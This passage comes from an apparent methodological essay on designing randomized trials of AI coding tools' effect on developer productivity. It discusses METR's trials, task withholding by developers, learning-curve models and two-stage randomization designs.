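A run-in can also bias the result. Developers who dislike the tool may drop out before measurement starts, leaving those who benefit most. If everyone has a run-in before a developer-level trial, the comparison group has used AI too, and no washout will remove what they learned. The alternative is to randomize first, have one group practice with AI while the other works without it, and start measuring both groups on the same date. This keeps the comparison group free of AI, but people may still drop out before measurement starts, and more may leave one group than the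 other.

### Modeling the learning curve

Instead of discarding the learning period, researchers can estimate how the effect changes with exposure, meaning the amount of AI a developer has already used. They add two terms to METR's regression:

log Tᵢ = α + β₁·AIᵢ + β₂·Hᵢ + β₃·(AIᵢ × Hᵢ) + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

- Hᵢ is the number of hours the developer had used AI before issue i.
- β₁ is the effect of AI on a beginner.
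- β₃ is the change in that effect with each hour of use. If practice helps, it is negative.
- β₂ is the change in AI-disallowed times as those hours build up. It would be positive if developers lost unaided skill, but it also reflects fatigue and anything else that changes during the study.

Becker and colleagues used a model of this form to compare groups of developers, replacing hours with a yes-or-no characteristic, such as whether a developer had used Cursor before.

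This approach needs no extra setup, but it needs far more data. Comparing AI's effect in the first half of each developer's tasks with its effect in the second half doubles the standard error, from about 0.08 in METR's trial to 0.16. On the hypothetical curve, the effect changes by only about 0.10 between the first and second ten hours of use. METR would have needed about 21 times as many tasks, or roughly 5,000, to detect that change reliably.

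The equation also assumes that every hour of practice helps equally. A straight line through the hypothetical curve at 0 and 20 hours would predict an 83% saving after 200 hours, but the curve itself gives 18%. Using the logarithm of hours allows for diminishing returns, but a short trial still can't show where the curve levels off.

Hours of AI use aren't random, so researchers could instead use the number of AI-allowed tasks each developer has already been randomly assigned. If the order of tasks is fixed in advance, this number is random, but it doesn't vary much. By a developer's ninth task, its standard deviation is only 1.4 tasks, or about three hours of work. Researchers could spread developers' exposure more widely by randomizing starting dates or by randomly giving some developers a larger share of AI-allowed tasks.

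### Fixing the tool version

Researchers can keep everyone on the same model version throughout the trial, so that any improvement over time can't come from a better model. But the result may be out of date by the time the trial ends. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers gained access to three major new models between September 2025 and February 2026. A six-month trial that started just before the first of these and kept the old model would have measured how well people had learned to use a model three releases behind.

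Fixing the tool's version also makes AI-allowed work less natural. Developers who have a better model for the rest of their work may barely use the old one, and the trial would then understate what AI can do for them. METR avoided this by letting its developers use any tool they liked.

Researchers who allow updates should at least record the model and version used on each task, so they can describe the mix of tools behind the average. He et al. doubt that such records would have let them separate the effect of new models from the effect of practice in their data, because developers took months to adopt each release and used AI increasingly over the same period.

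## What happens when developers refuse to work without AI?

A task-level trial requires developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many no longer wanted to. Some declined to join METR's second trial and others kept certain tasks out of it, so METR considers the results an unreliable measure of how much AI helps.

### METR's second trial

The trial began in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of open-source projects, including newer, smaller and less mature ones. METR again randomized each task after developers had submitted it, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

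| Group | Developers | Change in completion time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Averaging the second trial's two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an estimate that tasks took 6% less time when AI was allowed. The interval runs from 16% less time to 5% more.

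The returning developers' result differs from the first trial's by a little over two standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the change. But the first trial's 19% also includes six developers who didn't come back, and AI may have affected them differently. The results for returning and new developers differ by only about one standard error, which is little reason to think that AI helped the returning developers more.

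METR believes, partly because of conversations with participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Its main concern is that certain developers and tasks were missing from the data, and collecting more data in the same way wouldn't add them.

The pay cut probably made this worse. Suppose a developer values her time at $100 an hour and has a task that would take her 2 hours with AI or 20 without. If the coin flip rules out AI, she has to work 18 extra hours. If she is paid $150 an hour, those hours leave her $900 better off, but at $50 an hour they leave her $900 worse off, so she has a reason to keep the task out of the trial.

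METR's interviews and surveys suggest that the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI, with pay also contributing. Since the tools and the pay both changed between the trials, comparing the trials can't show how much each mattered.

### Before and after the coin flip

If a developer or task drops out before random assignment, the result of the assignment can't be the reason. The remaining tasks are still alike on average in both conditions, so the comparison is fair, but it covers fewer developers or fewer kinds of work. If tasks drop out after assignment, and more often in one condition than the other, the comparison itself may be wrong.

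Developers who decline to join a trial are missing from its sample before assignment begins. METR found that a growing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI. When METR invited back one developer from its first trial, they were torn because they wanted to help but also liked using AI. METR concludes that it is missing the developers with the most optimistic expectations of AI.

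Developers who refuse to work without AI may not be the ones who save the most time with it, since developers in the first trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them. Some may refuse because AI makes work easier or more pleasant, so refusal is better evidence of what developers prefer than of how fast they work.

Developers can also withhold tasks before assignment. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20 hours alone. If that estimate was right, the trial was missing tasks on which AI cuts the time needed by 90%.

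Unfinished tasks are different because developers abandon them after learning whether they can use AI. In the first trial, developers dropped seven AI-disallowed tasks and six AI-allowed ones, or about 6% and 4% of the tasks completed or dropped in each group. This difference could easily be chance. METR reports that in the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks.

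The resulting bias depends on which tasks developers abandon. Suppose AI makes no difference, but developers give up on the 10% of their AI-disallowed tasks that overrun their forecasts the most. With as much task noise as in the first trial, the remaining AI-disallowed times would be about 11% too short on average, and AI would seem to make tasks take 13% longer. Adjusting for forecasts can't fix this, because the abandoned tasks are the ones whose forecasts were much too low. If developers instead abandon tasks that AI would have done well, but that would have taken about as long as forecast without it, the comparison stays fair.

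One developer finished no AI-disallowed tasks, so a regression without a separate baseline for each developer, like the main one in the first trial, compares their AI-allowed tasks only with other people's work. Removing this developer keeps the comparison fair for everyone else, but it excludes someone who probably relies heavily on AI.

Researchers can calculate how much unfinished tasks might bias the result. If developers finish 95% of their AI-allowed tasks and 80% of their AI-disallowed ones, the researchers discard 16% of the finished AI-allowed tasks, so that the same share of assigned tasks remains in each group. They do this twice, once discarding the tasks that took longest relative to their forecasts and once discarding those that took least.

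With the first trial's task noise, the true effect could then be anything from a 16% time saving to a 19% slowdown when the apparent effect is zero. This range doesn't include sampling error. It also assumes that having AI never makes a developer abandon a task she would otherwise have finished.

METR judged unfinished tasks to be a less severe problem than missing developers and withheld tasks. Only unfinished tasks make the comparison unfair, but METR may still be right, because a handful of them among 800 tasks would hardly change the result.

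### How much could the withheld tasks change the result?

Suppose AI saves 5% on the tasks developers submit and 50% on the tasks they withhold. If they withhold 40% of their tasks, and both kinds would take equally long without AI, the overall saving is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%

The trial would find 5%, however many tasks it included. That would be correct for the submitted tasks but much too low for a developer's whole workload.

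The 23% depends heavily on the assumptions. In the next table, AI always saves 5% on the submitted tasks.

| Share of tasks withheld | Saving on withheld tasks | Length of withheld tasks without AI | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | Same as submitted tasks | 23% |
| 40% | 20% | Same as submitted tasks | 11% |
| 10% | 50% | Same as submitted tasks | 9.5% |
| 40% | 50% | Three times as long | 35% |

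METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of all tasks withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of tasks would be missing, as in the third row. METR says selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

TFD's reanalysis of the public data, published on a mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum, partly tests whether AI helps more on the tasks developers expect it to help with. AI reduced completion times by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the other tasks.

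The difference is in the direction METR expects. Similarly, developers in the first trial saw no slowdown on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. But TFD tried different cutoffs and chose one that made the difference larger, and the post doesn't give intervals. Only fairly long tasks can have an expected saving of an hour, so the cutoff also partly separates long tasks from short ones.

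TFD's largest estimate for any single developer, the 25% saving mentioned earlier, is smaller than the gains some developers report for themselves, but the developers who gain the most may have chosen not to take part.

TFD then built a scenario for the missing data with assumptions that deliberately favor AI. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble those AI helped most. The calculation has three steps:

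1. Add the seven-point difference between the two kinds of task to the overall saving of 6%, which gives 13% for the missing tasks. The average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%.
2. Do the same for the missing developers, starting from the largest individual saving of 25%. The average of 25% and 32% is 28.5%.
3. Average the two results.

These rounded numbers give 19%, and TFD reports 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise, not a best guess. The largest of 57 individual estimates is an extreme figure to use for half of all developers, but the scenario can't include savings much larger than any the trial observed. If half of the work were missing and AI saved 90% on it, as the developer with the 20-hour issues expected, the overall saving would be 48%.

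METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. The main reasons developers gave for staying out of the study or withholding tasks suggest that the true time saving is larger. But it could also be smaller, because chance may have made the estimate too favorable to AI, and the unfinished tasks and unreliable time reports could bias it in either direction.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the new data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models. The intervals for both groups include zero, so that conclusion relies partly on what METR believes about the missing work.

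### Would randomizing developers solve the problem?

METR expects randomizing developers instead of tasks to reduce some of the problems with task selection, but to worsen those with developer selection and lower the trial's statistical power.

Randomizing developers can make the comparison unfair if they submit their tasks after learning which group they are in. Developers without AI may leave out the work they find most painful, while those with AI have no reason to withhold anything. In a trial that randomizes tasks, such omissions only narrow the range of work studied, but here they can leave the two groups with different kinds of tasks.

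In the last row of the table, the tasks that everyone submits take 60 minutes without AI and 57 with it, and the other 40% take 180 minutes without AI and 90 with it. The AI group submits everything and averages about 70 minutes per task. The group without AI withholds the long tasks and averages 60, so AI seems to make work take 17% longer, when it actually saves 35% of the time on the full list. Adjusting for forecasts would remove much of the error if the forecasts for the long tasks were as accurate as those for the other tasks.

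Collecting the lists before assignment makes the comparison fair again, but it also gives developers a reason to withhold tasks, because one who dreads doing a 20-hour task by hand still has a 50% chance of having to. The best way to prevent withholding is to measure everything developers do during the trial, so that they don't choose which tasks to include. Trials that count output do this, but they have the problems with counting described earlier.

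METR is probably right about the second claim. A developer in a task-level trial knows she will do about half of her tasks without AI, while a developer in a developer-level trial has a 50% chance of working without it for the whole study. The average amount of work without AI is the same, but many people would find a month without it harder to accept than a few scattered tasks.

Developers who join a trial may leave when they learn their assignment. Suppose a trial assigns 50 developers to each group, and ten quit the group without AI. Those ten would have averaged 140 minutes per task without AI, while the other 40 average 100. The group's average falls from 108 minutes to 100, so a true saving of 20% would look like about 14%. If a developer quits a trial that randomizes tasks, her tasks disappear from both conditions.

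An employer can randomize access to AI among its staff without asking for volunteers, but the staff may still object. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early because employees objected, even though Copilot only completed code at the time. Developers who now rely on agents would probably object sooner or use AI secretly.

Randomizing developers instead of tasks reduces power, but the loss may be small. For 57 developers with 14 tasks each, the earlier formulas and example values give a standard error of 0.05 when tasks are randomized and 0.10 when developers are. The second figure falls to about 0.06 if forecasts capture nearly all the differences in developers' usual speed. In the first hypothetical example, the estimate missed 18 percentage points of savings because developers withheld tasks, far more than the extra standard error. A developer-level trial would be worth some loss of precision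 if it could measure all of its participants' work and keep them from leaving.

### Ways to keep a comparison without AI

METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for two months might do so for a week. If the trial also covers all of her programming that week, she has less opportunity to keep tasks out of it. She could still postpone the tasks that suit AI until the week is over, so the researchers would have to choose the tasks or the dates themselves. A week is also too short for most learning, so such trials suit developers who already know the tools.

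Higher pay should reduce refusals but can't eliminate them. If 800 tasks averaged two hours each, paying for the work would cost $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. Researchers could also randomize the rate they offer each developer. If developers who joined at the higher rate saved more time with AI than those who joined at the lower rate, the lower rate probably kept out people whom AI helps more. The trial would need many developers to detect that difference, but the share who accept each offer would still show how strongly pay affects participation.

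When researchers assign the same tasks to everyone, developers can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best, but they can still decline to join or quit partway. The tasks also have to be new to them, so the trial no longer measures experienced maintainers working on their own code, which was the unusual strength of METR's first trial.

### Comparing AI tools with each other

A trial avoids refusals if every participant has AI. In METR's fixed-task pilot, participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the performance that participants using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. METR describes this as a 1.8-fold speedup, or 45% less time.

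The result comes from a single task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research. It also measures only the gap between two models. In principle, researchers could compare each new model with the one before and multiply the ratios, but the errors would accumulate. The comparison between the oldest model and no AI would still need people willing to work without AI.

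METR doesn't seem to have published another trial with a condition that disallowed AI between February and the end of November 2026. The pilot is the closest it has come to doing so.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a different way to avoid needing a group that works without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each of about 50 tasks would take a programmer without AI, then measure how long people take with the newest tools. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take 80 hours without AI. The paper estimates that testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000 if tasks took an hour on average with AI, or more with experts in fields such as cybersecurity.

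This replaces the missing comparison with a guess. Suppose researchers estimate that a task takes 60 minutes without AI, but it really takes 50. If developers finish in 54 minutes with AI, the tool seems to save 10% of the time but actually makes the task take 8% longer. An error of that size matters much less if AI cuts 80 hours to one. The method could also track improvement between models fairly well, since the same wrong estimate would apply to each.

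METR is also using surveys, which don't require anyone to stop using AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work, and how much they would have to be paid to go without AI tools. The median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that gain. The question about payment measures how reluctant people are to work without AI, but their answers will also reflect comfort and habit.

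Records of AI use don't depend on people's memories. According to *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of METR's list of research notes, Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using Claude Code to estimate an upper bound on the time agents saved. Transcripts show what people asked an agent to do, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it and judge whether anyone would have done it at all. METR's tests of agents working alone measure what an agent can do, but not how much of a developer's time it saves.

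## Can one trial randomize both developers and tasks?

Researchers can randomize both in two steps. They first randomly assign each developer to be allowed AI on none, half or all of their tasks. For developers in the "half" group, they then randomly choose the tasks on which AI is allowed. The "none" and "all" groups form a developer-level trial, and the "half" group is a small task-level trial. Comparing the "half" group with the other two shows how AI use on some tasks affects the rest, which is hard to measure with either design alone.

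### Where the design comes from

Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, proposed two-stage randomization for problems such as infectious disease, where one person's risk depends on who else is vaccinated. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, worked out how precise such trials are. They assume that people within a village or school can affect each other but people in different ones can't. In a coding trial, each developer corresponds to a village and her tasks to its people, so AI use on one task can affect her other tasks but is assumed not to affect a colleague's.

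*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes task-level and developer-level randomization as special cases of a design that randomizes both. The trial is task-level if every developer has AI on the same share of tasks, and developer-level if the only shares are 0% and 100%.

Economists already use two-stage trials. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) cites one on school choice in India. The best-known trials of AI coding tools, including METR's and those at Google and Microsoft, had only one stage.

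### What each comparison measures

Suppose a two-stage trial produces these average times:

| Group | AI-allowed tasks | AI-disallowed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 minutes |
| Half | 84 minutes | 94 minutes |
| All | 78 minutes | |

Four comparisons are useful:

- **Carryover:** AI-disallowed tasks take 94 minutes in the half group and 100 in the none group. Having AI on other tasks makes these tasks 6% shorter.
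- **AI on a single task:** Within the half group, tasks take 84 minutes with AI and 94 without, or 11% less. A task-level trial would report only this figure.
- **Fuller exposure:** AI-allowed tasks take 78 minutes in the all group and 84 in the half group, or 7% less. Developers in the all group get more practice with AI and never have to switch back to working without it, but they also build on more AI-written code.
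- **Full adoption:** Tasks take 78 minutes in the all group and 100 in the none group, or 22% less.

The first three time ratios multiply to give the fourth (0.94 × 0.894 × 0.929 = 0.78), so the trial separates the effect of full adoption into three parts.

Baird and colleagues also compare everyone in a partly treated group with the untreated groups. Here the half group averages 89 minutes over all its tasks, so allowing AI on half of the work saves 11% overall. This comparison can reveal gains on some tasks that cause losses on others. Their example is job training that helps trainees get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

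Something similar could happen if developers kept their best hours for AI-allowed tasks. If those tasks took 90 minutes and AI-disallowed ones took 110, a task-level trial would show an 18% saving. But the average across all tasks would be 100 minutes, the same as in the none group, so AI would have saved no time.

Developers' reactions to their assigned group can bias the carryover comparison. Those who learn they will have no AI for the whole trial may lose motivation, or work harder to prove they don't need it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both reactions as threats to a trial. In the example, if low morale slowed the none group from 97 minutes to 100, it would account for half of the apparent carryover.

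Comparing the three groups also can't show whether carryover speeds up AI-allowed tasks. In an earlier example, AI could have saved 10% on the task itself plus 10% on every task through learning, or 19% on the task itself with learning that helped only on AI-disallowed tasks. Either way, tasks would take 100 minutes in the none group and 81 in the all group. In the half group, AI-allowed tasks would take 81 minutes and AI-disallowed tasks 90.

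A fourth group, in which each developer is allowed AI on only one task, would distinguish the two explanations. That task would take 90 minutes under the first explanation and 81 under the second, because the developer wouldn't yet have learned from earlier AI use. Baird and colleagues describe a trial by Sinclair, McConnell and Green (2012) that included a similar group, with only one household treated per cluster. In a coding trial, 20 developers with one AI-allowed task each would give a very imprecise estimate.

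### What could 60 developers show?

Suppose 60 developers are split into three groups of 20, and each developer does 16 tasks. As before, A is the variance in developers' usual speed, V is the variance in the effect between developers, and E is the variance from task noise, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. G is the number of developers per group.

| Comparison | Variance | Standard error | Smallest detectable saving | Same, if A is zero |
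|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on a single task | (V + 4E/n)/G | 0.08 | 20% | 20% |
| Carryover | (2A + 3E/n)/G | 0.11 | 27% | 15% |
| Fuller exposure | (2A + 2V + 3E/n)/G | 0.13 | 30% | 21% |
| Full adoption | (2A + V + 2E/n)/G | 0.12 | 28% | 17% |

In the carryover formula, a developer's average has a variance of A + E/n in the none group, where she has n AI-disallowed tasks, and A + 2E/n in the half group, where she has only n/2. As in a developer-level trial, the two variances add. (The formula assumes that carryover is equally strong for everyone, and under that assumption the standard errors of Baird and colleagues give the same result.)

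The half group would need about 92 developers to detect a 10% effect of AI on a single task. Detecting carryover of 10% would take about 175 developers in each of two groups. Detecting the 6% carryover in the example would take about 500 per group, or 1,500 in a three-group trial.

The last column assumes that forecasts capture all the differences in usual speed, as they nearly did in METR's first trial. In that case, 60 developers are enough to detect carryover of 15%. But forecasts would have to predict differences between developers as accurately as differences between one developer's tasks, and we can't be sure of that from METR's data.

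Dividing the developers into three groups also makes the usual estimates less precise. A task-level trial with all 60 developers could detect a saving as small as 12%, compared with 20% in the three-group design. A developer-level trial with all 60 could detect 23%, compared with 28%.

Using more than three shares reduces precision further. Baird and colleagues calculate standard errors for 100 clusters of ten people with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The standard error for the average treatment effect is 0.087 when half of the clusters are fully treated and the rest are untreated. It rises to 0.113 when the clusters are split into five equal groups that treat 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of people. Offsetting that increase would take almost 70% more clusters. But with five groups, researchers can see whether spillover grows steadily as more people are treated or only beyond some threshold.

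### Choosing the shares

A trial mainly about carryover can leave out the all group. Baird and colleagues show that if researchers care equally about treated and untreated people, they should treat half of each partly treated group and leave 41% to 50% of groups untreated. With the figures above, 48% of developers should have no AI. Dividing the 60 developers into two groups of 30 would reduce the smallest detectable carryover from 27% to 22%.

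Researchers can also leave out the none group, so that nobody has to give up AI completely. If they only want to know how task times change as the share of AI-allowed tasks rises, Baird and colleagues recommend two equally large groups with shares far apart. Here the best shares are about 13% and 87%, so one group would be allowed AI on two of its 16 tasks and the other on 14. But to estimate the effect of full adoption, researchers would have to extend the trend to 0% and 100%, which is only safe if carryover changes steadily with exposure.

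A Dutch trial of care for frail elderly people faced a similar recruitment problem. According to *The design of the Dutch EASYcare study*, the researchers worried that doctors would see little reason to refer patients if they knew that all of them would get regular care. So in the first step of a two-step procedure, they randomized the doctors into two groups without telling them which group they were in. Concealment would work less well in a coding trial, because a developer whose first six tasks are all AI-disallowed will probably guess her group.

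### Giving the control group AI later

With delayed access, every developer eventually gets AI, but chance determines when. Medical researchers call the group that waits a wait-list control. *The BETTER WISE protocol* describes a plan to assign 64 Canadian physicians either to a cancer and chronic disease screening program or to a wait-list.

In a coding trial, delayed access provides the staggered start suggested earlier for separating the effect of practice from that of better models. Suppose half of the developers start using AI in month 1 and the rest in month 4, and a better model comes out in between. They might have these average times:

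| Group | Month 1 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | 95 minutes, new to AI | 75 minutes, three months of practice |
| Delayed access | 100 minutes, no AI | 85 minutes, new to AI |

The early group's times fall by 21%, from 95 minutes to 75, but that figure combines the effects of practice and the new model. In month 4, both groups have the same model, so the 12% difference between the early group's 75 minutes and the delayed group's 85 comes from practice. Beginners in month 4 take 11% less time than beginners in month 1 (85 minutes against 95). That reduction comes from the better model and anything else that changed between those months, such as tips the delayed group picked up from colleagues while they waited.

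Both comparisons are between different people, so they need large groups. With 30 developers per group and 16 tasks each in month 4, the trial could reliably detect only a practice effect of about 25% or more. Detecting the 12% in the example would take about 300 developers. Everyone is using AI by month 4, so the trial also can't measure its full benefit then unless developers still do some randomly chosen tasks without it.

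A six-week delay, like the one at the third company that Cui and colleagues studied, is too short to measure the effect of months of practice.

Delayed access can make recruitment easier, since everyone who joins gets the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends offering AI to the control group after a study, for fairness. But the offer only attracts people who don't have the tool yet. Developers who already use agents every day would have to give them up for three months if assigned to delayed access, so the design suits a company introducing a new tool better than a trial that recruits existing users. Developers who know they will get AI later may also postpone tasks that suit it, so researchers should fix the task lists for both periods before assigning anyone.

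### Developers who won't accept a no-AI assignment

Neither design solves the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI. A two-stage trial may make it worse, because a third of the developers would have no AI at all. If some of them leave after learning their assignment, the estimates of carryover and full adoption may both be biased, since they depend on the none group. The comparison within the half group would still be fair. The comparison between the half and all groups would be too, if nobody left either group.

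Researchers could ask developers beforehand which assignments they would accept, then randomize each developer only among those assignments. Developers who would accept "half" or "all" but not "none" could still help measure the effect of going from "half" to "all". Researchers would have to analyze them separately from developers willing to accept any assignment, since the two groups may benefit differently from AI. Developers who would accept only "all" can't contribute to any comparison.

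If the developers used AI before the trial, the difference between the none and half groups measures only the carryover that arises during the trial.

### What the 2026 guidelines recommend

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of assignment to the level at which participants affect each other. If teammates share AI output, for example, researchers should randomize teams. Randomizing individuals instead can bias the estimate and make it look more precise than it is, according to the guidelines.

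This rule would favor randomizing developers if it were applied to carryover between one developer's tasks. That seems too strict when carryover is likely to be small. With 60 developers, randomizing developers instead of tasks raises the smallest detectable saving from 12% to 23%, which is a large loss of statistical power to avoid a bias of a few percentage points.

Evidence from medicine also suggests that leakage between conditions is often tolerable. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covered 234 articles on trials of complex mental health treatments. Typically, about one in eight people in the control group had received the treatment. In trials that randomized both clusters and individuals, the review found little evidence that effects differed between the two methods. If developers used AI on one in eight of their AI-disallowed tasks, a true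 saving of 20% would look like about 18%. But therapy is harder to get than a chatbot, so leakage could be greater in AI trials.

The guidelines recommend restricting access to AI to limit contamination, and tracking AI use with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings to measure it. Researchers should define compliance in advance, for instance as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks, and check whether compliance differs between conditions. The main analysis should compare people or tasks as assigned, and a secondary analysis should estimate the effect among those who complied.

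The guidelines also recommend that researchers:

- register the protocol and analysis plan before the trial, and explain any later changes
- state the type of design in the title
- record how and when they randomized, including the software and random seed
- report the intraclass correlation and how much the effect varies between people
- test whether the results depend on learning, task order or changes to the AI system.

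Researchers running a two-stage trial should also register the share of AI-allowed tasks in each group and choose one main comparison. Otherwise, they could pick whichever of the four comparisons gives the most striking result.

According to the guidelines themselves, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Their strict threshold for new claims would also increase the number of developers needed to detect 10% carryover from about 175 per group to about 300.
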